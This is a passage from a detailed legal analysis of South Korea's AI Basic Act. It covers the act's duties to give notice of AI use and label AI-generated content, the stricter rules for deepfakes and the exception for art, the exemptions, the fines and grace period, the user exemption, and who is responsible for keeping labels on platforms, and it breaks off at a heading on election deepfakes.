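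The technical argument is not very convincing. The game's recording tool could satisfy the decree by writing one line of metadata into the file and showing a short message when the player saves it, without identifying every AI-made tree in the scene. Jung's argument about purpose is better. If AI controlled one shopkeeper in a ten-minute recording, a label suggesting that AI generated the whole recording would mislead viewers. Still, a share button inside the game fits the guidelines' description of an export function. A studio that follows Jung's advice is relying on a law firm's reading of the act rather than on the ministry's text.

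### A cartoon picture from sign-up to download

Suppose a company in Seoul runs a chatbot app built on another firm's model. A customer asks for a picture of her cat as a detective, in the style of a webtoon (a Korean online comic), views it in the chat, and then saves it to her phone. Under the Act, the company is an AI-using business operator and the customer is a user.

The company must make sure users can learn that the app runs on generative AI before they start using it. It can put the notice in the registration form, in the terms of use, or on the app's first screen.

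The company has to show on the screen that the output comes from AI. It can do this with an opening message, such as "AI generates the replies and pictures in this chat", or with a logo that stays in the chat window. The picture of the cat doesn't need its own mark while it remains in the chat. If the opening message also makes clear that the app runs on generative AI, it can serve as the advance notice too, and the sentence in the terms is optional.

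When a user downloads an AI-generated picture, the message in the chat is no longer enough. The company can either place a small visible logo in the picture, or put a watermark or metadata in the file and show the user a message at that moment explaining that AI made it. Metadata without the message would break the rule and, at least under the guidelines, so would the message without any label on the file.

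The company has this choice because nobody would take the detective cat for a real scene. Digital Today reported that the ministry, at a briefing on January 21, 2026, gave animated webtoons as an example of output that may carry an invisible watermark. If she had asked for a lifelike photograph of the cat on her sofa, the company would have needed a label she could recognize herself.

She might also use a share button to send the picture to a friend, which counts as an export too. The friend will see the label if the company chose a logo. If it chose metadata, the message appeared on the sender's phone, and the friend will learn that AI made the picture only if the sender mentions it or the friend's app reads and displays the metadata. This hardly matters for a cartoon, but it could matter more for an AI-written report, which also counts as ordinary output however convincing it is.

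### When AI use is obvious

The decree waives some or all of the notice and labeling duties in certain cases. Shin & Kim list two: when the use of AI is obvious, and when an operator uses AI only for its own internal business. The decree also lets the science minister add further categories.

AI use can be obvious from the name of the product or service, text on the user's screen, the outside of the product, or the output itself. The exemption for obvious AI use partly overlaps with the ordinary ways of complying. A company that writes "powered by generative AI" on its first screen, or puts a similar statement on a speaker's case, has already given advance notice and has little need of an exemption.

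The exemption matters more when a product's name alone is enough to qualify. An app called AI Cartoon Maker would probably not need to state separately that it uses AI. Brand names are less certain, because a student may know that ChatGPT is an AI service while someone who has never used a chatbot may not. Under the rule for deepfake outputs, companies should consider the age and circumstances of their main users. Shin & Kim's summary of the exemption includes no such test, so it is unclear whose knowledge counts.

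A clear name may not help much once the output leaves the service. Everyone who opens AI Cartoon Maker can see what it does, but a picture saved from it does not carry the app's name unless the company adds it. Because the exemption, as summarized, covers both notices and labels, a company might argue that its obvious use of AI frees it from labeling downloads. That reading would undo much of the guidelines' stricter treatment of exported output. It makes more sense to judge separately whether AI use is obvious from the service and from the file. The words "all or part" in Shin & Kim's summary leave room for this, since an operator could be exempt from advance notice and still have to label the file.

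Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at Bae, Kim & Lee, told the technology news site ZDNet Korea in August 2026 that clearer exemptions were the most urgent improvement to the transparency rules. Kang wanted the government to list specific exempt cases, such as translation, spelling and grammar corrections, and minor style changes.

These cases are difficult because it is unclear how much AI has to contribute before its output needs a label. Suppose someone writes a letter and an AI tool corrects four commas. The tool may run on the same kind of model as a chatbot, and the corrected letter is technically its output, but a label stating that AI generated the letter would be misleading because a person wrote nearly all of it. Translation is harder to classify, since the AI chooses every word of the new text while the ideas come from someone else. A rule about obvious AI use does not settle either case, because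 it concerns only whether people can tell that AI was involved.

The minister might be able to solve this quickly by adding categories, which would not require a vote of the National Assembly. One bill would instead amend the act to exempt simple editing, such as color correction or adding a background, according to 안 (2026), *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* ("About ten bills to amend the AI Basic Act").

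### Internal business use

Many businesses don't need the exemption for internal use. A company that uses another firm's AI in its own work is normally just a user, with no duties under Article 31. The guidelines give the example of a film producer who puts AI-generated effects into a movie. The exemption matters for an operator that also uses AI internally, such as a chatbot company whose staff summarize meetings with the company's own model.

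At the Hwawoo seminar, Jung applied the same distinction to games. A studio that uses a commercial AI tool to draw concept art or write quest text during development is probably only a user of that tool. If the studio builds generative AI into the game, so that players talk to AI characters or read text the AI writes as they play, it becomes an AI-using business operator and must give them notices and labels.

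The outcome can look odd to players. A game with thousands of AI-made pictures could need no label if the studio made them with someone else's tool before release, while a game drawn entirely by hand would need a notice if a single character used AI to chat with players. The distinction makes sense as a rule about who supplies an AI service, but players can learn much less from it about how much of a game AI made.

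Kang raised a more serious example at a November 2026 seminar, covered by 김 (2026) in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* ("How far does high-impact AI extend?"). A financial company develops its own AI and uses it to screen loan applications. Because the customer is offered a loan and the AI stays inside the company, the company could argue that it does not "provide" AI to anyone, and so is neither an AI developer nor an AI-using business operator. On that view, it would not have to tell applicants that AI screens them.

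Kang treated an exemption for such a lender as a possible reading that the law should rule out, because people need to know about the AI before they can challenge its result or ask for redress. The act lists loan screening as an area of high-impact AI, which would be a strange choice if lenders could avoid the duty by building their own systems. But the definition of an operator depends on providing AI, or products and services that use it, to others. In one example, Shin & Kim treats a business that develops generative AI and provides loan screening services as an operator, but those could be services that it sells to other lenders.

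The position of a lender that buys its screening software is clearer. Under the ministry's reading, the lender is a user, like an employer that buys hiring software, so the seller owes the advance notice to the lender rather than to the loan applicant, who is no better off.

The lender might also have an employee make the final decision. At the January briefing, the ministry treated systems with human involvement in the final decision as controllable and excluded them from high-impact AI, according to Digital Today. The duty of advance notice would then not apply unless the system also used generative AI. Kang doubted that a human decision makes these cases easy, because someone still has to work out how much the AI score influenced the employee.

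## Labels on deepfakes and the exception for art

A company has much less choice in how it discloses a lifelike AI-generated picture or video than a cartoon. Under Article 31(3), the company must use a notice or label that lets users clearly recognize that an AI system generated the output. According to Shin & Kim's summary, Article 23(3) of the decree adds that users must be able to check the notice or label easily by sight, by hearing or with software, and that the company must consider its main users' age, physical condition and social circumstances.

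### What counts as difficult to distinguish from reality

The act does not set a standard of realism or specify whose judgment counts. In practice the operator decides first, because it has to label the output when providing it. The science ministry could disagree in an investigation once the grace period ends, and a court would make the final decision.

The definition doesn't require a real person, so a realistic video of an invented newsreader in an invented studio can meet it. EU law is narrower. *Recital 134*, part of the EU AI Act's explanatory text reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, describes deepfakes as resembling "existing persons, objects, places, entities or events".

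Webtoons and animation clearly fall outside the definition of a deepfake. According to Anime News Network, they can carry hidden labels, while deepfake-style content carries visible ones. The Korea Times (2026) gave deepfake images from Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, as an example of content that would need watermarks under the new rules. Film footage in which AI makes an actor look thirty years younger should also count as a deepfake, because the technique is meant to make viewers accept the face as real.

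A photorealistic video of a dragon flying over Seoul is harder to classify. It may look exactly like camera footage, but nobody would believe that the event happened. The video is a deepfake output if the test is whether it looks real, but not if the test is whether viewers would believe it. The wording slightly favors the appearance test because it describes the sound, image or video rather than the viewer's state of mind. However, labeling the video would do little to serve the rule's purpose of preventing deception, since nobody would be deceived.

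Whether an output counts as a deepfake can also depend on whose judgment is used, since an expert may quickly spot an AI-made face that fools someone scrolling on a phone. The decree mentions the main users' age only as a condition on how to label a deepfake output, so it doesn't settle whether to judge realism from their perspective. A company that generates thousands of clips a day can't decide each case individually, so the safest policy is to treat everything photorealistic as a deepfake output, even though some labels will be unnecessary.

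### Why a hidden label is not enough

Metadata and invisible watermarks help only people who check for them. Someone who thinks a video is real has no reason to check, so a hidden label doesn't reach the viewers the rule is meant to inform. Hidden labels are less of a problem on cartoons, which viewers are unlikely to mistake for real footage.

According to Shin & Kim, the guidelines explicitly state that the machine-readable methods for exported output do not apply to deepfakes. A company can still add an invisible watermark, which may help identify the file later, but the watermark cannot replace a label that people can see or hear.

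The decree is less clear. Park reads it as accepting only labels that people can perceive, but the Korean version of Shin & Kim's newsletter lists software as one way users may check the label. BSA found the same option in the draft decree, so the government probably kept it after the comment period. The ban on relying on hidden labels alone therefore seems to come only from the non-binding guidelines.

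A company could try to use this gap by writing "made by AI" into a video's metadata, pointing to free software that displays the field, and arguing that users can easily check the label with it. The argument is weak because the act, which ranks above the decree, requires that users can *clearly recognize* that AI made the output, and most viewers will never open the software. It would be stronger if the video player read the metadata and showed an "AI" badge automatically, because the software would then show viewers the label without their having to do anything.

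### Images, video and audio

The guidelines treat the three kinds of exported output differently:

| Exported output | If it is ordinary | If it is a deepfake output |
|---|---|---|
| Image | A logo, or a hidden label plus a message | A logo or another visible mark in the image |
| Video | A logo, a notice at the start, or a hidden label plus a message | A logo or similar mark throughout the AI-generated part |
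| Audio | A spoken notice at the start, or a hidden label plus a message | A spoken notice at the start |

The video rule is the strictest. A title card at the start is enough for an animated clip, but a realistic one needs a mark for as long as the AI material plays. People often start watching a video partway through or see only a short excerpt, and they can still see a permanent logo.

The English version of Shin & Kim's newsletter describes the mark as lasting for the "entire playback". The more precise Korean version refers to the whole AI-generated segment. If a ten-minute documentary contains a 40-second AI reconstruction, the logo has to stay on screen for all 40 seconds but not for the rest of the film. This also informs viewers better, because a logo over the whole film would cast doubt on the real footage.

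The guidelines are much milder on audio. They ask for a brief statement at the start and expressly do not require a label throughout. That is understandable, since repeating "this is AI" every few seconds would ruin a recording, while a logo in the corner hides little of a picture. But it leaves cloned voices poorly covered, because anyone can cut the opening statement from a fake phone message and leave the rest with no audible label. An audio watermark would be a sensible addition, though the guidelines don't require one.

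The company can label either the deepfake itself or the screen around it, as long as the deepfake stays inside the service. Users must still be able to recognize clearly that AI made it, so a sentence in the terms of use is unlikely to be enough.

### Considering the main users

The decree requires companies to consider who mainly uses the service but does not prescribe a type of label for each group. An app for young children could use a spoken message or a familiar symbol, because some of its users can't read. Disability also affects which format works, since a blind user can't see a logo and a deaf user can't hear a spoken notice. "Social circumstances," the vaguest of the three factors, might cover people who have little experience with AI or read little Korean.

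In care calls, an AI system telephones people, often older people living alone, to ask how they are. Jeong Ju-yeon (2026), a legal specialist at the start-up support group Startup Alliance, lists these calls in *AI기본법 '표시의무', 현장은 무엇을 고민하는가* ("What companies are struggling with in the AI Basic Act's labeling duty") among the services that could have lighter duties or an exemption, arguing that they serve the public and have no deceptive purpose. Both points are fair, but the decree's condition weighs against relaxing the duty. An 85-year-old who thinks a person calls every morning needs a clear notice more than most users do, and a short sentence at the start of the call takes little effort to add.

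The condition leaves a gap because it refers to the service's users and not to later viewers. The provider of a video tool for professional editors can choose a label with those editors in mind, even if most of the people who eventually watch the videos are members of the general public.

### The exception for art

Article 31(3) relaxes the rule when a deepfake output is an artistic or creative work or part of one. The company may then give the notice or label in a way that "does not hinder their display or appreciation", as Chambers' *A Blueprint for AI Governance* paraphrases the provision. The company must still disclose that the work is AI-made, as a summary of the act by National Yang Ming Chiao Tung University in Taiwan also notes.

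Shin & Kim describe two ways to use this freedom. A company can show the label at a different time from the main content, for example on a card before a film or in the closing credits. It can also use non-visible means. The Korean newsletter also applies its word for "non-visible" to watermarks and metadata, so the exception apparently allows the hidden labels that the guidelines otherwise rule out for deepfakes.

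A hidden label with no message would probably not be enough. The decree requires at least one message alongside a hidden label for a cartoon, and it would be strange if a lifelike scene in a film needed less. A careful company would at least tell the person who downloads the scene that it was made with AI.

The meaning of "artistic or creative" is a bigger problem. Almost any generated video is creative in some sense, so a broad reading would exempt nearly all of them. The references to exhibition and enjoyment suggest something narrower, such as films, dramas, games and gallery pieces, which people watch or play as works. Jeong asks where the limit lies in film, advertising, games and graphics, but the act does not define it.

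### Are visible labels required "without exception"?

Every deepfake output needs a notice or label, which people must normally be able to see or hear for themselves, but a work of art may carry a more discreet one. This exception for art is in the act itself, and the guidelines repeat it in their instructions for video. In January 2026, The Asia Business Daily reported that deepfake content needs a clear label recognizable by humans "without exception". This is accurate as a contrast with ordinary output, but wrong as a statement of the law because it leaves out the exception for art.

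Article 23(4) of the decree exempts obvious and internal AI use, which complicates even this. The internal exemption makes sense for a realistic test video that never leaves the company, but the exemption for obvious use is a poor fit for deepfakes, which by definition look real. Jeong writes that companies have trouble finding examples of how the exemptions work, and expects them to read the exemptions cautiously.

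### A news anchor, first alone and then in a drama

Suppose a customer asks a Seoul company's public video generator for a 40-second clip of a news anchor reporting that a bridge has collapsed. The anchor, studio and bridge are all invented, but the clip looks like a real broadcast, so it is a deepfake output.

When the customer previews the clip in the app, a clear statement beside the player is enough. When she downloads it, the company must put the label in the clip itself. A small "AI-generated" logo on screen for all 40 seconds would follow the guidelines, but a card at the start would not. Metadata would not either, even if the company also showed a message at download. If she exports only the anchor's voice, a short spoken statement at the beginning is enough.

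Now suppose she is making a thriller and wants the same clip to play on a television in the background of a scene. The clip is then part of an artistic work, and a logo would look out of place. The company may give her a version without the logo that has an invisible watermark, and show her a message when she downloads it. A line in the credits would also fit the exception.

The producer, not the company, writes the credits, and as a user she has no duty under Article 31. In Shin & Kim's example of film de-aging, the streaming platform that shows the finished film has no duty either. The company could require a credit in its contract with the producer, but if it relies on the watermark alone, the audience may never learn that AI made the anchor. If the service instead generated a complete short drama, the company could add a closing card to the file.

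The company also has to rely on her word, because the clip for the thriller is identical at download to one meant to start a panic, and anyone can tick a box marked "for a drama". A company that works only with film studios can reasonably assume that its customers are making films. A company whose generator is open to everyone would do better to keep the logo by default and supply files without it only to customers whose projects it has checked. Even then, someone could cut the 40 seconds out of the finished episode and post them without any visible label.

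### Satire, advertising and retouching

The act has no separate exception for satire or humor. In November 2026, ZDNet Korea reported on a popular AI video in which Samsung Electronics chairman Lee Jae-yong and SK Group chairman Chey Tae-won dance to a girl group's song. If appearance is the test, the video qualifies as a deepfake output when the faces and movements look real, even though most viewers would probably guess that it is fake. The tool's operator could then argue that the dance is a creative work and use a more discreet label. That argument seems reasonable for this video but is riskier for a deadpan fake interview, where the joke depends on people believing it for a while.

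Advertisements are creative too, and an advertiser may not want a logo over an expensive scene. Even if the exception were read broadly enough to cover ads, advertisers might still have to disclose some AI-generated content under a separate rule. In April 2026 the Fair Trade Commission, which polices unfair advertising, proposed that ads should identify AI-generated people who recommend products. Shin & Kim trace the proposal to ads in which AI-generated figures who look like real doctors or professors promote health supplements, cosmetics and medical services.

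Inside Retail Asia's *Korea tightens rules on AI advertising to prevent consumer confusion* (2026) reported in June that photo and video ads must keep the label visible near an AI-made figure while the figure is on screen. This rule binds advertisers, whom Article 31 usually treats only as users. An AI-made doctor who recommends vitamins would therefore need a visible label even if the video tool's operator successfully claimed the exception for art. The advertising rule would not cover an AI-made beach behind a real bottle of sunscreen, so only Article 31(3), with its unclear exception, could apply.

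Synthetic voices raise a similar doubt. Jeong distinguishes software that reads a book aloud for blind people from software that imitates a particular person saying things they never said. The risks are very different, but Article 31(3) is not limited to imitations of real people, so it could also cover a natural-sounding reading voice. A sentence at the start of the audiobook would easily solve the problem, though it would tell most listeners something they already know.

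The word "virtual" in the act helps to classify light retouching. A picture of a real street is hardly a virtual image just because AI has brightened it or removed some noise. Raising the resolution is a less clear case, because the AI adds details that the camera never recorded. Replacing a face clearly goes beyond light retouching. The descriptions of the guidelines do not settle the cases in between. According to Shin & Kim's Korean text, the guidelines call for a logo over the segment that AI *generated*, while Digital Today's English report refers to the segment that AI *edited*, which could include an entire news report with cleaned-up sound.

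Jeong would exempt simple corrections of brightness, color, resolution and noise, along with camera filters used for fun. The bill on simple editing that 안 described would also exempt added backgrounds. Putting a product photo on a plain white background is harmless, but a new background alone can make a politician photographed in an office appear to be in a casino. An exemption for backgrounds would therefore need a limit for pictures that look real.

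## Fines, and the questions users and creators asked about them

Article 43 of the AI Basic Act sets a maximum fine of 30 million won, about $20,400 in January 2026. Article 40 lets the science ministry investigate companies and order them to correct violations. Both articles apply only to AI business operators. Someone who makes or posts AI content with another company's tool is normally a user, and the ministry cannot fine users under this act, however realistic the content looks.

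### From investigation to fine

Under Article 40, the ministry may investigate a business it suspects of breaking the labeling rules or the act's safety rules for high-impact and very large AI systems. Officials can demand data, visit the company's premises and examine its business records, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. If they confirm a violation, the ministry can order the company to stop and correct it. Venture Square's guide for start-ups, *The Basic AI Act*, explains that a company may be fined under Article 43 if it disobeys the order.

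The ministry can skip the order for some failures but not for a missing label:

| Failure | What the ministry can do outside the grace period |
|---|---|
| An operator gives no advance notice (Article 31(1)) | Fine the operator at once |
| An operator leaves ordinary AI output unlabeled (Article 31(2)) | Order a correction, and fine the operator only if it disobeys |
| An operator provides a deepfake output without a clear notice or label (Article 31(3)) | Order a correction, and fine the operator only if it disobeys |
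| A foreign operator fails to appoint a required domestic agent | Fine the operator at once |
| A user posts AI content without a label | Nothing under this act |

Shin & Kim explicitly distinguish a missing advance notice, which leads to a fine, from a missing label, which leads to a corrective order. Bae, Kim & Lee and the Future of Privacy Forum list the same three grounds for a fine: giving no advance notice, having no domestic agent, and disobeying an order. Cooley adds refusing a government inspection. This is probably a loose paraphrase, since the other three lists agree, but a company would be unwise to refuse an inspection on that assumption.

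The ministry would also seem to need to issue an order before it can fine a company for failing to disclose a deepfake. It can fine a company at once for a missing "notice", but the Future of Privacy Forum describes that notice as one about high-impact or generative AI. Those are the terms of Article 31(1), while Article 31(3), which covers deepfakes, refers only to an "AI system". Someone could still argue that a missing deepfake notice counts, because Article 31(3) lets a company either notify users or label the output.

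Oddly, this means a company that forgets a sentence in its terms of use risks an immediate fine, while one that releases thousands of unmarked fake news clips gets a chance to comply first. A practical argument for the difference is that anyone can check whether a notice exists, but people may reasonably disagree about whether a clip looks real or a label is clear enough. An order also tells the company what the ministry expects before it has to pay anything. The drawback is that an order mainly helps with future output, since it cannot add a logo to clips that people have already downloaded and shared.

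The maximum fine is 30 million won, and the summaries by Shin & Kim, Cooley and the Future of Privacy Forum do not list smaller amounts for a first offense. Even the maximum is small for a large company. It equals 0.3% of the 10 billion won in yearly AI revenue at which a foreign operator needs a domestic agent, and 0.003% of the 1 trillion won threshold for total revenue.

An order could cost a company more than the fine. The ministry can issue what Park calls "corrective or suspension orders", and Cooley writes that it can suspend a service that threatens safety. If the ministry ordered the company behind a popular image generator to stop offering unlabeled downloads, the company might have to disable downloads until it had a working label. A foreign company without an office in South Korea has another reason to obey, because if it were fined for defying an order, it would have to appoint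 a domestic agent regardless of its size.

Small companies worried about the investigations themselves. In April 2025, the Asia Business Daily called the investigation clause one of the act's most controversial provisions and reported fears that a single investigation could cripple an AI start-up. Part of the concern was that a competitor or an annoyed customer could easily report unlabeled AI content, which could trigger an investigation. The government said it might add exceptions through the decree. The trade group BSA also asked for clearer rules on how the ministry would use its investigative powers, according to Park.

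### The grace period

The ministry suspended investigations and fines for at least a year from January 22, 2026, so normal enforcement could begin no earlier than January 22, 2027. Shin & Kim say the suspension also covers corrective orders, which matters for labels because a company cannot disobey an order that the ministry has not issued.

In September 2025 the Ministry of Science and ICT planned to delay fines but had not decided for how long, according to Bae, Kim & Lee. In its November announcement, *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence*, the ministry promised at least one year without fines. The January terms of the grace period expressly covered investigations as well as fines.

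The ministry can still investigate an exceptional case if the harm to society is serious, for example if people have died or suffered violations of their human rights. The International Trade Administration says these cases are also exceptions to the delay in fines, while Shin & Kim mention only investigations. An app that failed to label cartoons would be unlikely to qualify, but a service that produced sexual deepfakes of real people might, because the images could violate those people's human rights. Even then, the ministry could use Article 40 only against the service, not the people who typed the requests.

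The duties have applied since January 2026, so a company whose chatbot gives no advance notice is breaking Article 31(1), even though the ministry is not acting on it. It is unclear from Shin & Kim's account of the terms whether the ministry could later fine a company for lacking a notice during the grace period. The question hardly arises for labels, because a fine would be possible only after the company had ignored an order from the ministry.

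In the meantime, companies can ask the AI Basic Act Help Desk how the duties apply to their products. The ministry runs the desk through the Korea Software Industry Association, according to the International Trade Administration.

### What news reports got wrong

Posting an unlabeled deepfake does not violate the AI Basic Act, although it may well violate another law. When the act took effect, some English-language reports gave the size of the fine without making clear who would pay it. The headline of Pulse's *Post a Deepfake, Pay the Price* implies that people who post deepfakes break the new law. The article describes companies' duties but does not explain that users are exempt.

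TRT World's *South Korea enacts comprehensive law to govern safe use of AI models* (2026) reported that "violations of the act" are punishable by fines of up to 30 million won. This is too broad, since a company that breaks the safety rules for high-impact AI first gets a corrective order, as it would for a missing label. The report described the duties as falling on companies and AI developers, but it did not specify who must add the required watermarks to AI-generated content, so someone who posts AI pictures could easily have thought the fine applied to them.

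PetaPixel's *South Korea's Landmark Laws Require Labels on AI-Generated Content*, written for photographers, correctly said that companies face the fines. However, it presented the fine as a direct result of failing to label content and did not mention that an order must come first. Citing The Guardian, it also reported that cartoons must include invisible watermarks, although a visible logo is enough.

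In the PetaPixel article, start-ups complained that the disclosure and labeling rules went too far and could slow innovation. Officials answered that 80 to 90 percent of the legislation promotes the industry. That does not really address the complaint, because the start-ups were objecting to one part of the act, and even a short provision can impose a heavy burden.

A mistaken headline about the act is more serious for illustrators and YouTubers than for companies. A company's lawyer will look up the act and find the right answer, but an illustrator or a YouTuber may see only the headline and not learn that they have no labeling duty.

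### People who make and post AI content

Someone who makes a picture with an image generator and posts it on Instagram does not have to label it under the act. The company behind the generator should have labeled the file when the person downloaded it. The Asia Business Daily reported that the ministry's guidelines exclude people who use AI as a tool for work or creative purposes. An employee who puts an AI-made illustration in a presentation does not have to label it either.

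Individuals can be operators too. If a student builds a portrait app on a company's image model and sells subscriptions to it, the student is providing an AI service and must provide the same notices and labels as a company. The student's posts on Instagram would still be exempt.

A YouTuber who makes videos with OpenAI's Sora is also a user, an example Shin & Kim give. OpenAI, as the operator, has to mark the clips. Park reports that the guidelines accept a Sora or Google Gemini logo on a video as a human-perceivable label, so the YouTuber's clips should already be marked. But someone who has never heard of Sora could mistake the logo for the name of a television channel, so it is doubtful that a logo alone always meets the act's requirement that users can clearly recognize AI output.

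If the YouTuber also ran an AI chatbot that talked to fans in their style, the YouTuber would have to tell fans they were talking to AI, as the company behind a virtual pop star would. The YouTuber would still have no duty to label the videos.

A webtoon artist or illustrator who uses another company's AI tool is a user, even if AI drew every panel. Selling the drawings makes no difference because, according to Park, the ministry does not count people who provide AI-made results as operators. The tool's operator must label the files that the artist exports. Since webtoons are ordinary output, the operator can put the label in the metadata and show the artist a message about it. Readers would see neither, and the artist would not have to tell them, so the act does little to help readers find out whether a person drew a series.

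A platform that only publishes finished webtoons does not provide AI, so it seems to have no duty either. If it gave its artists an AI coloring tool, it would become an operator for that tool and would have to label the pages they exported from it.

An online shop that makes product photos with another company's AI is in the same position as the artist, but it is more likely to notice the rule. A lifelike photo of a mug on a kitchen table could count as a deepfake output, so the tool's operator may have to put a visible mark in the picture, and the shop will probably not want another company's logo beside its product. Article 31 does not stop the shop from cropping the logo out, although advertising rules may still require some disclosure. If the shop offered customers an AI service, such as a virtual fitting room that shows them wearing a jacket, it would itself have to tell them about the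 AI in advance and label any pictures they saved.

Shin & Kim wrote in February 2026 that there was no legal basis to penalize anyone except operators under the act for removing watermarks or other marks during distribution. Park points out that removing them takes almost no skill, since people can crop an image or trim a clip.

The operator that added the label also seems safe from a fine. Article 31 requires it to indicate that AI made the output, but does not make it responsible for what people do to the file later.

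AI tools that erase logos are a harder case. If such a tool uses generative AI to fill in the area behind the logo, part of the resulting picture is AI-generated. The tool's operator might then have to add a new label after removing the old one, but the person who used the tool would still have no obligation.

### How safe the exemption is

The act's definition of an operator covers those who do business related to the AI industry, so it leaves out private individuals who post AI content, such as someone sharing pictures with friends.

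The exemption for businesses that use AI is less certain because it depends on how the ministry reads the word "provides". Park thinks a court could reasonably find that these businesses are not exempt. In his view, the phrase "AI-using business operator" fits a company that uses AI in its work better than one that develops or resells it. The National Assembly also modeled the act on the EU's AI Act, which covers businesses that use AI. The guidelines do not bind the courts, so a court that agreed with Park could decide that a film company or an advertising agency was an operator.

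The ministry's reading also has good support in the text. The definition requires the business to provide "AI products or services", and a film with a few AI-altered scenes is not obviously an AI product. The ministry decides whom to investigate and fine, and it is unlikely to pursue companies that its guidelines exempt. The risk for a film company or a shop is therefore low for now, but it would increase if the ministry changed its guidelines.

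### De-aging, from developer to viewer

A film can pass through several companies before anyone watches it, and only some of them have duties under Article 31. Shin & Kim, drawing on the ministry's guidelines, use the example of AI that makes an actor look younger:

| Who | What they do | Role under the act | Bound by Article 31? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology developer | Develops and supplies AI that recognizes and alters faces | AI developer | Yes |
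| De-aging service | Offers the technology to film producers | AI-using business operator | Yes |
| Film company | Plans, shoots and finishes the film | User | No |
| Streaming platform | Shows the finished film to subscribers | None | No |
| Viewer | Watches the film | None | No |

The de-aging service has to tell the film company that it used AI, which the company already knows because it ordered the work. Neither the film company nor the platform has to tell the audience, which knows much less. A label on the file may not reach the audience either, because the exception for art allows the service to use a hidden label. The film company will edit the scene and export it again with the rest of the film, which can easily destroy metadata.

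The table includes the technology developer among those with duties, even if it never deals with a film company. This appears to conflict with the ministry's guidelines, which apply the transparency duties to companies that offer AI directly to users, according to The Asia Business Daily. If an unlabeled scene led to an investigation, the ministry would have the clearest case against the de-aging service, because that service delivered the scene to the film company. According to Park, the presidential AI council has told the ministry to clarify how closely an operator's product must be connected to an output before the operator has to disclose it.

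If a large studio instead developed its own de-aging software and used it only on its own films, it would not be providing AI to anyone. No operator would be involved, so nobody would have to label the altered scenes. The same scenes would require a label if the studio hired an outside service.

There seems to be little reason for the audience's protection to depend on where a studio gets its software. Shin & Kim caution that duties can vary with a business's role and structure. For example, a studio that also rented its software to other filmmakers would be an operator when it did so.

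### Should users be exempt?

Exempting private individuals makes sense. Article 40 gives the ministry powers such as on-site inspections and access to business records, which would be far too heavy-handed for a teenager who posts an AI cartoon of a friend. If everyone who posted AI content had to label it, the ministry would also have to find out who made each picture and whether they had used AI. People would have to judge whether a retouched photo counted as AI-generated, which is difficult even for companies with lawyers. Requiring the companies behind a few tools to label output automatically is much easier.

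These arguments are weaker for businesses. The ministry's concern about the burden of compliance makes sense for a small shop, but a film studio with the budget for de-aging can add a disclosure line to the credits. The studio also knows better than the toolmaker what the audience will see.

The EU's compromise is to require "deployers" to label deepfakes. Park describes deployers as entities that use AI systems for business purposes, which would cover the film company and perhaps the professional YouTuber, but not the teenager. South Korea could likewise exempt private individuals while still covering the film company.

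The main objection to the exemption is that users decide which AI-generated content the public sees. This makes Park's claim that users are responsible for most deepfakes plausible, though he gives no figures.

This matters on YouTube, which more than half of South Koreans relied on as their primary news source in a 2023 survey. Jenny Town, a senior fellow at the Stimson Center, cites the survey in a text published with Lee's overview of the act. She also describes false claims about voter registration that spread during the 2025 presidential election, as generative AI was making such content faster to produce and more convincing. Someone who uploads an AI-made video with claims like these is a user under the act. YouTube, as long as it only hosts the video, seems to be in the same position as the streaming platform that shows a de-aged film. Viewers then depend on the video tool to add a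 label and on the uploader to leave it there.

Some content was never labeled. A person can download a freely available image model and run it at home, where no company marks the pictures. The developer may have built a watermark into the software, but cannot stop users from turning it off.

Still, a picture from a commercial generator needs a label when it leaves the service, no matter who posts it later, so it would be an exaggeration to say that the act leaves most AI content online unregulated. A visible label will usually reach viewers if the person who posts the picture doesn't alter the file. The gap consists of content whose labels people have removed, content that had only a hidden label, and content from tools that have no operator or whose operators ignore the law.

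Platforms could narrow the gap for hidden labels, without any new duty on the people who post, by reading the label in each uploaded file and displaying an "AI" badge beside the post. Park argues that machine-readable watermarks will be effective only if platforms and other distributors work together on common technical specifications and detection tools. Article 31 does not require them to do so.

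## Who answers for AI content after it is posted

The duties in the AI Basic Act end once a labeled video leaves the company that generated it. Users are exempt from Article 31, and a social network or streaming service that only shows the video does not count as providing AI. If the label disappears on the way to the viewer, the act holds nobody responsible. Other laws apply to people who post content, and some also apply to large platforms. Most of these laws deal with what the content does, such as deceiving voters or selling pills, and a label makes little difference under them.

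### Platforms and missing labels

A label can disappear by accident. Social networks usually recompress uploaded videos, which can strip out the metadata, though a visible logo normally survives.

Park Ji-yeon, a lawyer who heads the technology and media group at Bae, Kim & Lee, told a seminar in Seoul on November 16, 2026, that the AI Basic Act makes operators label AI output but does not clearly require the platforms where it spreads to keep the label, ZDNet Korea reported. Because one company adds the label and another has to preserve it, Park wanted legislation to spell out who is responsible. Park favored a separate law over an amendment to the act.

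There is a good practical case for leaving companies that only host other people's videos out of the AI Basic Act. The Act regulates businesses that provide AI, and adding hosts would greatly widen its scope. South Korea already regulates online services through the Network Act. The Korea Media Communications Commission (the media commission), which regulates broadcasting and protects users of online services, administers much of that law.

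A separate law would need coordination, however. The science ministry would decide how companies label files, while the media commission would probably supervise what platforms do with the labels. A platform can preserve a logo by leaving the picture unaltered, and it can copy metadata in a common format such as C2PA. But it can't check whether a hidden watermark has survived unless the toolmaker shares a way to detect it.

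ZDNet Korea's report includes no reply from a platform, but the Korea Internet Corporations Association had given the industry's position in December 2025, in response to a government plan for labels on posted content. According to Asia Business Daily's *Government to Block Fake AI Doctor Ads... Introducing 'AI-Generated Content Labeling System'*, the association argued that platforms should not be responsible when users damage or alter a label. It also wanted an exemption for creative content that is recognizably AI-made.

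The first point is fair if a user crops out the logo before uploading a picture, because the platform never sees the label. It is much weaker if the platform's own compression deletes the metadata. A law could require platforms to preserve the labels they receive without making them responsible for what happened before the upload.

A proposed amendment to the AI Basic Act would target people who deliberately remove labels by banning anyone from damaging, forging or altering them. Lee Sang-hwi, a lawmaker from the conservative People Power Party, introduced the bill on February 12, 2026. Break News reported a maximum fine of 30 million won. The ban on forgery would also cover putting an "AI-generated" logo on genuine footage of a politician to make people doubt it.

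The bill would need limits, though. An online shop that crops a generator's logo out of a product photo might face the same maximum fine as a company that ignored an order to label its output. Many people crop pictures to fit a screen, without meaning to deceive anyone.

### Election deepfakes

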